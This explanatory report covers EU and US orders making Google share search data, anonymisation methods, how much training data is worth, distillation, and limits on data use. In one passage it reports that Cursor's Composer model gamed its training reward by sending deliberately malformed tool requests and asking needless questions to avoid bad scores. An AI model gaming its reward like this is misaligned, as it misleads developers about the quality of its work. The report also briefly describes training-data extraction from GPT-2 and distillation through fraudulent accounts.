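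A single search can identify someone if it contains a passport number or a private web address. Such searches are rare, as are the long-tail searches that competitors most want. Damien Desfontaines, a privacy engineer whom the Commission paid to help design its method, writes in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors* that about 15% of the searches Google receives each day are new to it.

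Most rare searches are harmless. Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* argues that a search can be unique without identifying anyone. Millions of people could have typed "quiet dishwasher for small flat", even if only one person did. A good method would keep that search and remove a passport number.

### What Google offered in 2024

The Digital Markets Act, an EU law passed in 2022, places duties on the largest online platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Article 6(11) requires a gatekeeper that runs a search engine to give competing search engines its ranking, query, click and view data on fair terms, after anonymising any personal data. The duty applies without proof that the gatekeeper broke the law, which the plaintiffs in the US case had to provide. Google is the only search company covered so far.

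The dataset Google began offering in March 2024 used two thresholds to protect privacy, according to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026), which draws on the text of the Commission's decision. Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. It then released figures for a search result only if at least five signed-in users had seen that result in the same country on the same type of device.

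Suppose that 40 people worldwide search for "quiet dishwasher for small flat" in 13 months. The query passes the first test because at least 30 people typed those exact words. Anyone who left out "for" would not count, and if fewer than 30 had typed the exact words, Google would release nothing about the query. During one quarter, six people in Austria see a review site among the results on their phones, and three see a shop's page. Google releases the review site's average position, views and clicks. It leaves the shop out of the Austrian figures, but may include it in figures for the whole European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) if at least five people there saw it.

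*Anonymizing search click-and-query data while maintaining utility* (Jerome, Francis and Dewes, 2026) reports that this method removed more than 99% of distinct queries and 42% of total search volume. The two figures differ so much because a popular query counts once among distinct queries but may account for millions of searches. Jerome and Dewes work for DuckDuckGo, which wants the data, but the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* similarly puts the loss at between 90% and 100% of unique queries.

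The remaining data mostly covered common searches, which competitors already answer well. It was also 4.5 months old on average when they received it. The Commission found "no meaningful uptake" among the companies that could have licensed it.

### What the Commission ordered instead

The Commission opened proceedings in January 2026, published draft measures in April and adopted its decision, C(2026) 5091, on 16 July. The decision specifies what Google must do to comply. It neither finds that Google broke the law nor imposes a fine.

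| | Google's 2024 dataset | The Commission's order |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Quarterly totals for each query and result | Daily records of searches, at least seven days old |
| User behaviour | Views and clicks | Views, clicks and other actions, with times given as ranges |
| Location | Country | Region, or country if too few users share the same details |
| Length of access | Up to three years | Up to five years |
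| AI chatbots | Excluded | Eligible if they offer web search |
| Price | Based on the data's value | Based on the cost of sharing it |

Google must apply five main steps before it releases any records:

1. **Breaking up search histories.** Google removes usernames, IP addresses, exact times and other identifying details, so competitors cannot easily tell which searches came from the same person.
2. **Removing rare words and personal details.** Software finds full names, addresses and phone numbers in each query, then splits the query into words. If fewer than 50 people searched for any one of these in the past year, Google deletes the whole record.
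3. **Removing long searches.** Google deletes any query longer than 95% of those in the same language. The limit in English is somewhere between 50 and 75 characters. This catches private documents that people paste into the search box by accident.
4. **Blurring location and device.** Google replaces the user's location with a region of 150,000 to 800,000 people and records only whether the device was a desktop, phone or tablet. At least 1,000 signed-in users must share the same region, device type and language. If they don't, Google gives only the country, and if the group is still too small, it deletes the record.
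5. **Reconnecting some searches.** Google links up to three searches if a user clicked on a suggested query or added words to the previous one. Desfontaines gives the example of typing "grand prix" and then "grand prix attack", which is a chess opening. The second query already contains the first, so linking them reveals little about the user but a lot about what they meant.

The main improvement is in the second step, which counts how many people used each word instead of the whole query. These invented examples show the difference:

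| Search | Google's 2024 method | The Commission's method |
|---|---|---|
| "weather vienna", from thousands of people | Kept | Kept |
| "quiet dishwasher for small flat", from one person | Removed | Kept, because every word is common |
| "track parcel 7QX41B9", from one person | Removed | Removed, because the parcel number is rare |
| A paragraph from a medical letter, from one person | Removed | Removed, because it is too long |
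| "nurse sacked linz hospital appeal", from one person | Removed | Kept, because every word is common |

The nurse's search shows the method's main weakness. As Wolters Kluwer points out, a unique combination of common words can still get through. A colleague who knew about the dismissal might guess who had typed the search, but could not look up the nurse's other searches.

### Contracts, audits and price

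The Commission relies on contracts to reduce the remaining risk. A competitor must keep the data in a separate computing environment, log every use of it and delete it after 13 months. It cannot pass the data on, combine it with other data or try to identify anyone. An independent auditor must approve the competitor's systems before the competitor receives the full dataset, then check them again within six months and every year after that.

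To apply, a company must have run a search service in the EU for two years or, if it is newer, have raised more than €50 million. It also needs at least 50,000 monthly users there. Google checks that applicants meet these conditions and are not controlled by a foreign state that poses a serious security risk. Wolters Kluwer objects that public authorities, not a private company, should do this. In the United States the plaintiffs decide who qualifies, so Google has less power to keep competitors out.

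The order also lets an AI company use the data to improve how its chatbot finds web pages for grounding, but not to train a general-purpose language model. OpenAI could use it to improve ChatGPT's web search, for example, but not to make the underlying model better at writing or reasoning. The US judgment does not settle which of these uses is allowed.

Google can charge for the extra cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a limited return on the capital this requires. It can charge very large search services more. ChatGPT's search function might be one of them, since OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land's *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*.

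Low prices make the data affordable, but Wolters Kluwer argues that Google has an incentive to delay the data or make it less useful, because these sales earn it almost nothing and help its competitors.

### Is the data anonymous enough?

Google objects in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that the order would expose people's searches to "unfamiliar companies" without adequate anonymisation and without users' knowledge or consent. It also warns of risks to trade secrets and national security.

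Google's most specific evidence came from a test of the April draft. Sergei Vassilvitskii, a scientist at the company, told the Commission that a Google team had identified individual users in less than two hours. Desfontaines replies that the team ignored the contractual safeguards, used more resources than a competitor realistically would, and mostly did not check whether its matches were right.

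Google and the Commission's team also tested for different things. Google looked for the worst cases it could find, while the Commission's team asked whether an attacker would have a good chance of finding a chosen person's searches, identifying the author of a randomly chosen search, or identifying large numbers of people by simple methods. A dataset could pass all the Commission's tests and still expose a few people.

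Even so, the Commission accepted some of Google's findings. It enlarged the regions, removed web addresses for ads and raised the minimum group size in the fourth step from 50 users to 1,000. Brave, which runs a competing search engine and had less reason than Google to exaggerate the privacy risk, also criticized the draft. In TechRadar's *Google is not collaborative and not in the spirit of complying*, a Brave representative said that the draft did not protect users from re-identification.

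There is also a legal dispute about whom the anonymisation must protect. The Commission wants to protect only the person who made the search. If Alice searches for Bob, Google must hide Alice's identity but can leave Bob's name in the query, provided enough people have searched for him. The shared data therefore still contains personal information, so the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, applies to the companies that receive it. Wolters Kluwer objects that this reading would give Article 6(11) a lower standard of anonymisation than the GDPR.

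### Who checks Google?

DuckDuckGo likes the new method but worries about how Google will apply it. In an interview reported in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026), Aurélien Mähl, who works on public policy for DuckDuckGo, complained that competitors face strict audits while no outside auditor checks the costs and filters that Google reports. If Google's software mistook ordinary words for personal details, for example, competitors would receive fewer records and could not easily tell what was missing.

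The Commission has some control, because Google must send it both an itemised list of costs and technical information about the software that detects personal data. But this is weaker than the US arrangement, under which the Technical Committee can examine Google's source code and systems directly. The EU has much more detailed rules for anonymising the data, but the US judgment has a better way of checking that Google follows whatever rules the plaintiffs choose.

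### The court challenge

Google challenged the order in the EU's General Court in late September 2026, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). Google also asked the court to suspend the order until it decides the case, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). News outlets have not yet reported a ruling on that request.

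A suspension is hard to get. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Order of the Vice-President of the Court in Case C-460/26 R* (2026) refused to suspend a trade agreement because Poland had not shown that the agreement was likely to cause "serious and irreparable damage". Google can plausibly argue that a privacy breach would be irreparable, because nobody can make a competitor forget what it has seen. Showing that a breach is likely will be harder, since no company can receive the full dataset before passing an audit.

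The Commission expects sharing to begin in January 2027. Google planned to offer test samples from 16 November 2026, including a free one with 1,000 rows. The length limit alone removes about one search in twenty, and nobody yet knows how much of the data will remain after all the new filters, or whether competitors will find it worth the cost of the audits.

### Thresholds, differential privacy and controlled access

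Thresholds are easy to apply and check, but the result depends heavily on what Google counts. A threshold for individual words keeps far more data than one for whole queries, which removes nearly everything rare. Jerome and colleagues propose a lower word threshold than the Commission chose. They would remove a query if it contained either a word that appeared fewer than about ten times in a reference set of searches or a recognisable identifier, such as a phone number. In their tests, these filters and a rule for blurring location removed 7.25% of DuckDuckGo's English searches. They estimate the loss would be about 2% at Google's scale, because a word that is rare on DuckDuckGo may be common on Google.

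Neither kind of threshold offers a mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy does. It requires an element of chance in what a company releases, so that nobody can learn much about whether any one person's data was included. Formally, a method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible results:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

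A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, adding one person's data can make any result at most about 11% more likely. Google could publish the number of searches for "weather vienna" with this protection by adding a small random amount to the total, which would hardly affect its usefulness.

But differential privacy removes harmless rare searches along with revealing ones, much as Google's 30-user threshold did. Suppose only one person searched for "quiet dishwasher for small flat". Without her data, a differentially private method would almost never release those exact words, so it must almost never release them with her data either. Desfontaines says a formal guarantee of this kind would be "largely incompatible" with making the data useful to a search engine.

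Controlled access protects the data by restricting who can use it and how. It can preserve much more detail, but it works only if companies obey the rules or auditors catch them when they don't. The Commission combined it with thresholds because neither was enough on its own. The Commission's filters make it hard to identify people, and its contracts and audits discourage companies from trying to.

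This combination seems reasonable for search data. It loses some useful records and leaves some privacy risk, but a competitor should learn far more about rare searches than it could from Google's first dataset.

### Why chatbot conversations are harder to share

The same method would work badly for an AI developer's usage data. Search queries are short, and other people often use the same words, but a conversation with a chatbot can be thousands of words long and is almost always unique.

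Suppose that one word in 200 is too rare to pass the rare-word rule, and that rare words are spread evenly. A four-word search would pass about 98% of the time, but a 1,000-word conversation would pass less than 1% of the time. A length limit of 75 characters would be even stricter, removing most messages longer than a sentence. A developer could delete only the rare words, but the rest of the conversation might still identify the user.

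Breaking up chat histories would also destroy much of their value. Unlike most searches, a message such as "make the second paragraph less formal" does not make sense on its own. The developer would have to keep the messages together for a competitor to learn anything from them, but a sequence of messages can identify people, as sequences of searches did in the AOL logs. The Commission's limit of three linked searches, if applied to messages, would cut most long conversations into fragments.

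People also tell chatbots things they would not type into a search engine. Someone might search for "redundancy pay rules" but tell a chatbot where they work, how long they have been there, what their manager said and how their health has suffered. Hiding the user's account details would do little to protect their privacy if the text describes them. The Commission's distinction between the person searching and the person they search for would also be much less useful, because in many conversations they are the same person.

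The boundary between the two kinds of data is already unclear, because Google's AI Mode lets people hold conversations inside its search engine. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) noted that the April draft left the role of AI prompts and outputs uncertain.

Training a model on shared conversations also puts privacy at risk, because language models can memorise parts of their training text and later repeat them to other users. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by prompting it and checking its output against its training data. Some of the recovered text had appeared in only one training document. A competitor could keep the conversations in a secure environment and still leak them by releasing a model trained there.

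To address this risk, the Commission's order requires competitors to test the models they train on the search data for signs that they reproduce identifiable records, and it bans training general-purpose models on that data. These rules suit search because a company can use the data to train a model that ranks web pages without writing text for users.

They would suit usage data much less well. A main reason to want another developer's conversations is to train a general-purpose model on them, so the same ban would remove much of their value. The competitor could train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's conversations can affect the model, but this usually makes the model less capable, and the competitor would still have to hold the original conversations. The developer sharing the data could instead provide artificial conversations that a model wrote to resemble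 real ones, but that model might repeat details from the originals.

The safest option would be to let a competitor study real conversations in a closed environment and take away only general findings, such as what people ask for and where chatbots fail them. These findings would help the competitor decide what to work on, but it would still have to find its own training data.

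## How training data differs from search data and default contracts

An advantage in training data is usually easier for competitors to match than Google's lead in search data, but harder for a court to remove. A search company without Google's click records has almost nowhere else to get similar data. An AI developer that lacks a competitor's training data can often crawl, buy, commission or generate something similar, and can sometimes learn from the competitor's model instead. However, taking data away from a developer does not undo the training it has already done with that data.

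### Web text, licensed content and parent companies

Much of a model's pretraining data comes from the public web, which any developer can crawl. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, took 55% of the training text for its 2022 language model Chinchilla from two collections of web pages, 30% from books, 10% from news, 4% from code and 1% from Wikipedia (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022).

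Chinchilla's developers had more text than they used. They trained the model on Wikipedia more than three times over, but on only about a fifth of the news and an eighth of the code. Four million books supplied three times as much of the training text as 1.1 billion news articles. A competitor with the same files would still have had to work out which ones to use and how often.

Google has an advantage here because few publishers can risk blocking its crawler, while they lose much less by blocking an AI start-up's. Even so, most of this material is available to anyone with enough storage and engineers.

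Developers also license archives from publishers and other owners. The owner can usually license the same archive to a competitor unless the first licence is exclusive, and an exclusive licence could raise its own antitrust questions. The fee is a poor measure of what the archive adds to a model, because it may also pay for protection from a copyright suit or for the right to show current articles in a chatbot's answers.

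Some AI developers can draw on data from their company's other services. Google has YouTube and its search index, Microsoft owns GitHub, Meta has Facebook and Instagram, and xAI has X. Competitors can collect some of the public material on these services, though the terms of use may forbid it. They cannot get the private records. Under the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google may collect Search and YouTube history when people use those services with Gemini, and may use what it collects to improve its AI models. Google has not disclosed how much of that history it uses in training.

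A large store of data has not guaranteed a better model. Google had all these sources in 2025, but Gemini had no clear technical lead when Judge Mehta heard the evidence on remedies.

### Conversations with users

Usage data is harder to replace because each developer collects it from its own customers. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI as products that collect conversations to improve their responses. Most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default, as Barrett reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026).

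The exact rules differ. The table draws on Google's notice, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings*.

| Developer | Does it train on consumers' chats? | What it may still use after an opt-out | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | Whole conversations that the user gives feedback on | No training by default |
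| Anthropic | Yes, if the user's settings allow it | Conversations flagged for safety, to improve its safety systems and research | Separate commercial terms |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Feedback, along with up to 24 hours of recent chats | Work and school accounts may have separate terms |

Anthropic introduced its current approach in August 2025. According to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company keeps new conversations for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise.

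*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of leading developers' privacy policies, criticizes the different treatment of consumers and businesses as a two-tier system. This difference also affects competition. People at work give chatbots many of the tasks that developers most want their models to master, but developers can't train on most of those conversations unless the customer agrees, so the company with the most business customers does not automatically have the most training data.

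Some of the best public evidence of what usage data is worth comes from Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool. It trains its own model, Composer, with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and adjusts so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from people using the current version of the model and turns their reactions into scores. For example, an edit scores higher if the programmer keeps it. Cursor can release an updated model every five hours.

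The measured gains were small. According to a summary of Cursor's results by daily.dev, a site for programmers, users kept edits from one version of Composer 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The model also learned to raise its scores without doing better work. It sometimes made deliberately malformed requests to its software tools to avoid a bad score, or asked needless questions to delay making an edit.

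The company reported these figures itself, and they cover one round of improvement, so they do not measure the combined effect of many rounds. But the process closely resembles Google's loop, because in both a popular product produces the data that improves it.

### Examples, practice tasks and synthetic data

Developers pay programmers, doctors, lawyers and other experts to write example answers and grade the model's attempts. A competitor can hire experts too, so this data protects a developer only for the time a competitor would need to collect a similar set. That could still be a long time in a field with few qualified people.

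Practice tasks for reinforcement learning need a way to check the answer, such as a set of tests for a computer program. Developers can generate many of these tasks automatically. In one of Cursor's methods, an AI agent removes a feature from working software, and the model has to rebuild it so that it passes the original tests. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. Cursor also had to keep making the tasks harder, because the model began to solve most of them during training.

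A company may need little pretraining data of its own, as Cursor's model Composer shows. Cursor built Composer on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are free to download. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 rivalled Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at coding for a fraction of their price. Cursor had users, software engineers and practice tasks, and got most of the benefit of pretraining from Moonshot.

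Synthetic data, the last main kind, is material that a model writes for another model to learn from. It includes rewritten web pages, invented textbooks and worked solutions to problems. Anyone with access to a capable model can produce it, although cost and quality vary widely.

### What another ten trillion tokens would add

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, then fitted a formula to the results:

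L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- **L** is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Lower is better.
- **N** is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- **D** is the number of tokens the model trains on.
- **E** is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- **A** and **α** determine how much loss comes from the model's limited size, and how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
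- **B** and **β** do the same for the limited amount of data.

The 2022 paper gives E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Suppose that a developer doubles its training data from 10 trillion tokens to 20 trillion. The part of the loss that depends on data changes as follows:

410.7 / (10 trillion)^0.28 ≈ 0.094

410.7 / (20 trillion)^0.28 ≈ 0.077

For a model with 500 billion parameters, the total loss falls from about 1.827 to 1.810, or by less than 1%. On average, the model gives the correct next token a probability about 1.7% higher. If the developer had only one trillion extra tokens that nobody else could get, the loss would fall by about 0.0025.

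These numbers come from older experiments and are not a forecast for today's models. The experiments behind the formula stopped at 500 billion tokens, a twentieth of the starting point in this example. The published constants were also slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper and found that the fitting software had stopped too early and that rounding had made the fit worse. With the corrected constants, the same doubling reduces the loss by about 0.008, half as much as with the published ones.

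A small change in loss can still matter, because the formula does not show which abilities improve. Chinchilla itself was evidence that more data helps. It used the same computing budget as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

Under the formula, more computing power can also make up for some missing data. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, so doubling the data doubles the computation. With the 2022 constants, a developer limited to 10 trillion tokens could get the same improvement as doubling its data by making its model about 4.2 times as large, which would take about 4.2 times the original computation. The larger model would also be much more expensive to run. But a larger model cannot reduce the part of the loss that comes from limited data, so this only works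 up to a point.

### Repeating and rewriting the data

A cheaper option is to use the same text again. Earlier experiments found almost no harm from about four passes through a dataset, worthwhile gains up to about 16 passes, and none after 40, according to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026). A common formula for the effective amount of data is:

effective data = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

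U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant that researchers estimate from experiments. The first few repeats are worth nearly as much as new text, but later ones are worth less and less. The total cannot exceed U × (1 + R*). *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds that too many repeats can make a model worse, because the model fits the details of its training text too closely.

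If these results hold at a large scale, a developer with 10 trillion tokens could train on them twice and benefit nearly as much as a competitor with 20 trillion. The exception would be a subject that its own data hardly covers, since training on the same web pages again won't give a model the information in a hospital's private records.

Rewriting the text can help more than repeating it. Researchers at Meta trained over 1,000 language models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). With a large enough training set, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training on ordinary text. Models trained on mixtures that included invented textbooks showed signs of "model collapse", in which training on a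 model's output degrades later models.

*BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that its method for generating synthetic text made training up to 7.7 times faster than with open web data, and up to 2.7 times faster than with a leading synthetic dataset. The difference between the two synthetic datasets suggests that how the text is generated matters a lot. A developer could give a competitor all its raw text and keep much of its advantage by not explaining how it filtered, rewrote and mixed that text. Similarly, the Google judgment requires Google to share its click records but lets it keep its algorithms and most of its ranking signals.

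The scaling formula counts every token equally, so it can't measure the value of a particular dataset. The 2022 calculation suggests that a developer gains little by adding more of the same text to an already huge collection. It is almost no help in estimating the value of a few million expert solutions to problems that earlier models could not solve.

### A contract, a click log and a training set

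The differences matter for a court because the Google remedies applied to two quite different things, contracts that the court could change and records that it could order Google to share. A training set shares some features with each.

| | Default contract | Click log | Training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a court end it? | Yes, by banning its terms | It can restrict use of the log or order sharing | It can ban future use, but past training remains |
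| Can a competitor copy it? | No, but it can bid for the next one | Yes, after Google removes personal details | Often in part, by collecting the same material |
| Does it go stale? | It expires on a fixed date | Quickly for news, slowly for general patterns | Slowly for books, quickly for practice tasks |
| Can anyone measure its contribution? | Roughly, from how many users stay when a default changes | Roughly, by retraining ranking systems on less data | Only with costly training experiments |
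| Does the advantage outlast it? | Partly, in users' habits and in the data and revenue it brought | A little or a lot, depending on the system that used it | Yes, in the model and perhaps in its successors |

Unlike a ban on exclusive contracts, which opens the next deal to competitors, a ban on using a training set may not give competitors any new access. If a developer scraped public web pages, no agreement kept other companies from scraping them too, so the court has no exclusion to end.

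A training set is a collection of files, so it is technically easy to copy, but the developer may not have the right to share those files. A publisher's licence may not let the developer pass articles on, and Anthropic tells its users that it does not sell their data to third parties. A court might be able to override such private promises, but this would affect publishers and users who had done nothing wrong.

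Age affects each part of a training set differently. Practice tasks lose their value once models can solve them. Old conversations partly record the mistakes of a model no longer in use, which is why Cursor learns from interactions with its current version. But Anthropic's five-year retention period suggests that it expects some older conversations to stay useful.

The most serious difficulty is measuring how much particular data contributed to a model. Judge Mehta did not ask Google to separate the clicks it owed to its contracts from the rest, but someone could try, because a search log lists individual searches that might be sorted by how each user reached Google. A trained model contains no such list. Each training example adjusts many of the same parameters, and later examples adjust them again.

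The most direct way to test how much the disputed data contributed to a model would be to train the model again without it and compare the two versions. This would be extremely expensive for a leading model, so researchers usually train much smaller models and extrapolate. The result also depends on the model's other training data. Suppose a developer has two large collections of medical text with much the same content. Removing both would badly damage the model's medical knowledge, but removing either one alone might make little difference, so an expert witness for the developer could truthfully testify that neither collection mattered much.

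Google's own systems already differed in whether the advantage from data would outlast the data itself. Navboost memorises clicks and would soon be out of date without new ones, but RankEmbed would keep what it had learned even if Google deleted the logs. Language models are an extreme version of RankEmbed in this respect. When a Claude user opts out of training, Anthropic stops using their stored chats in future training runs, but models already trained on those chats keep what they learned from them.

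The advantage gained from a dataset can also outlast the model trained on it. A developer could delete the dataset, use the old model to generate examples on the same subjects, and train a new model on those examples. The new model would acquire some of what the old one had learned without being trained on the original files. An order that covered only the files would not remove the data's influence from a trained model, which is a separate technical problem.

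### How distillation spreads an advantage

Competitors can also use distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. The weaker model can pick up skills that the stronger one learned from private examples, even though the competitor never sees those examples.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how this works on a small scale. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

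In September 2026, three US security agencies accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies extracted billions of tokens, often through proxy services that hid where the requests came from. The agencies called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement" to it. They also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data.

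The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The discrepancy is a reason to be careful with the advisory's details, though it does not refute the broader accusation.

The volume of data suggests that distillation helped most in post-training. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global (2026). If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, that would be 16 billion tokens, or less than 0.2% of a 10-trillion-token pretraining set. Distilled answers would be far more valuable in post-training, where a relatively small number of good examples can teach a model to reason through a problem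 or use software tools. The skills that the agencies list, such as coding and reasoning, fit this explanation.

Sources disagree about how much distillation explains China's progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and settling the question would take the kind of training experiment described above. AsiaOne notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

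American developers try to prevent distillation through their terms of service. OpenAI restricts the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids training a competing system without its permission. But a company that uses false accounts and proxies is hard to identify, let alone sue. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that US developers had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. The US agencies also recommend technical defences, including subtly changing the answers sent to suspected distillers.

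Distillation itself is legal and common. In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, which Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed, urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorized copying. China's commerce ministry said the same month that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). *America's Open-Model Paradox*, from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, also describes Western laboratories using Chinese models as teachers. Many Chinese developers release their models' weights, so a Western company can often distill these models without creating a false account.

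Terms against distillation protect a developer's investment from competitors who would copy its work instead of doing their own, but they also keep the benefits of its private data from spreading. The Google judgment resolves a similar conflict in Google's favor, since it does not require Google to answer synthetic queries and allows it to restrict the scraping of its results. Google's click records leak less easily than an AI developer's private data, because search results show which pages ranked highest but not the millions of clicks behind the order.

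### Is data scarcer than computing power?

Sharing data will not help competitors much if computing power or talent limits AI developers more than data does. Data may be the tighter limit because the supply of good text is limited while computing budgets keep growing. In the corrected Chinchilla scaling formula, the exponents for model size and data (α and β) are nearly equal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of tokens to parameters therefore stays almost constant as budgets grow. A developer with four times the computing power should thus roughly double both the size of its model and the amount of training data.

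Developers often want more data than the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers train small models on far more text so that they are cheap to run. The Chinese campaigns are also evidence that data is valuable, because companies don't set up thousands of accounts to collect something they could easily make themselves.

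The case for computing power is that it can produce or replace much of the missing data. Developers can use it to repeat text, rewrite it, generate practice tasks, and let a model attempt each task many times. Data cannot replace computing power in the same way, because a company with a huge archive and too few chips cannot train on all of it. Even distillation partly fits this argument, because a company that copies a stronger model's answers benefits from the computing power its competitor used to produce them.

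These explanations are hard to tell apart in the case of Kimi K3. In July 2026, DW reported that Moonshot's new model matched or beat Claude Fable 5 in some tests with far less computing power. Good engineering may have made up for a shortage of chips. But the US agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. If so, some of the reduction in computing power came from Anthropic's work.

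Talent matters because someone has to discover how to use the other two inputs. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on the same computing budget because its researchers found a better balance between model size and data. They published the finding, so other developers could use it for free. Leading companies now have a reason to keep such discoveries secret, and an order to hand over training files would not reveal them.

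For ordinary pretraining text, the evidence suggests that computing power is scarcer than data. Competitors can collect most of the same text, more text brings only small improvements, and open-weight models let a company such as Cursor avoid most of the work of pretraining. Data is more likely to be the limit for tasks that the public web covers poorly and whose results a computer cannot easily check, such as negotiating a contract or finding a fault in a particular factory. A developer with millions of users doing such tasks could have a lead that competitors would need years to match with money and chips alone.

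## Limits on using data: separation, publisher control and model deletion

A regulator can also let a company keep its data but restrict what the company does with it. Judge Mehta put no such limit on Google, and the plaintiffs had already dropped a proposal to bar Google from using data it could not share. Other authorities have gone further. European rules limit how the largest platforms move personal data between their services, and the UK now lets publishers keep their work out of Google's AI. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies destroy models they built from people's data.

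### Separating a company's services

Under Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act, a gatekeeper needs a user's consent to combine personal data from one of its main platforms with data from its other services, or to use that data in a service it provides separately. Google, for example, cannot use someone's YouTube history to personalise Google Maps unless that person agrees. The European Commission does not have to show that the practice harms competition. A user who refuses must still get an equivalent, less personalised service, and the gatekeeper can ask again only once a year.

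Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, took this approach before the EU did. In 2019 it ordered Facebook to stop merging users' Facebook data with data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites without consent. It later opened a case about Google's data terms under Section 19a of the German competition act, a 2021 provision for companies with exceptional power across several markets. It provisionally found that Google gave users too little choice about how it combined their data. Google settled in October 2023 by promising to give users sufficient choice about this in more than 25 services that the EU rule did not cover, including Gmail, Google News and Google Assistant.

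How well a consent requirement protects users depends on the alternative they are offered. In November 2023 Meta began asking Europeans either to accept personalised advertising based on their combined data or to pay a monthly subscription. The Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 because it had not offered a free version that used less data, and Meta agreed to provide one from January 2026. Even a fair choice may change little if people click whichever option gets them to the service fastest, much as they keep a preset search engine.

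If a user refuses, the company has to keep the data separate internally. It can label each record with its permitted uses, limit which employees and programs can read it, and log every use. The Commission required something similar when Google bought Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, in 2020. Google promised that for ten years it would store European users' health data from Fitbit devices separately and not use it for advertising, with an independent trustee checking that it complied.

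These barriers are hard to add to systems that were not designed for them. In a 2021 document later published by the news site Motherboard, Facebook engineers compared their users' data to ink poured into a lake, which nobody can put back in the bottle. Barriers also restrict only the uses they name. The Fitbit promise concerns advertising, so by itself it would not stop Google from training a medical model on the same data.

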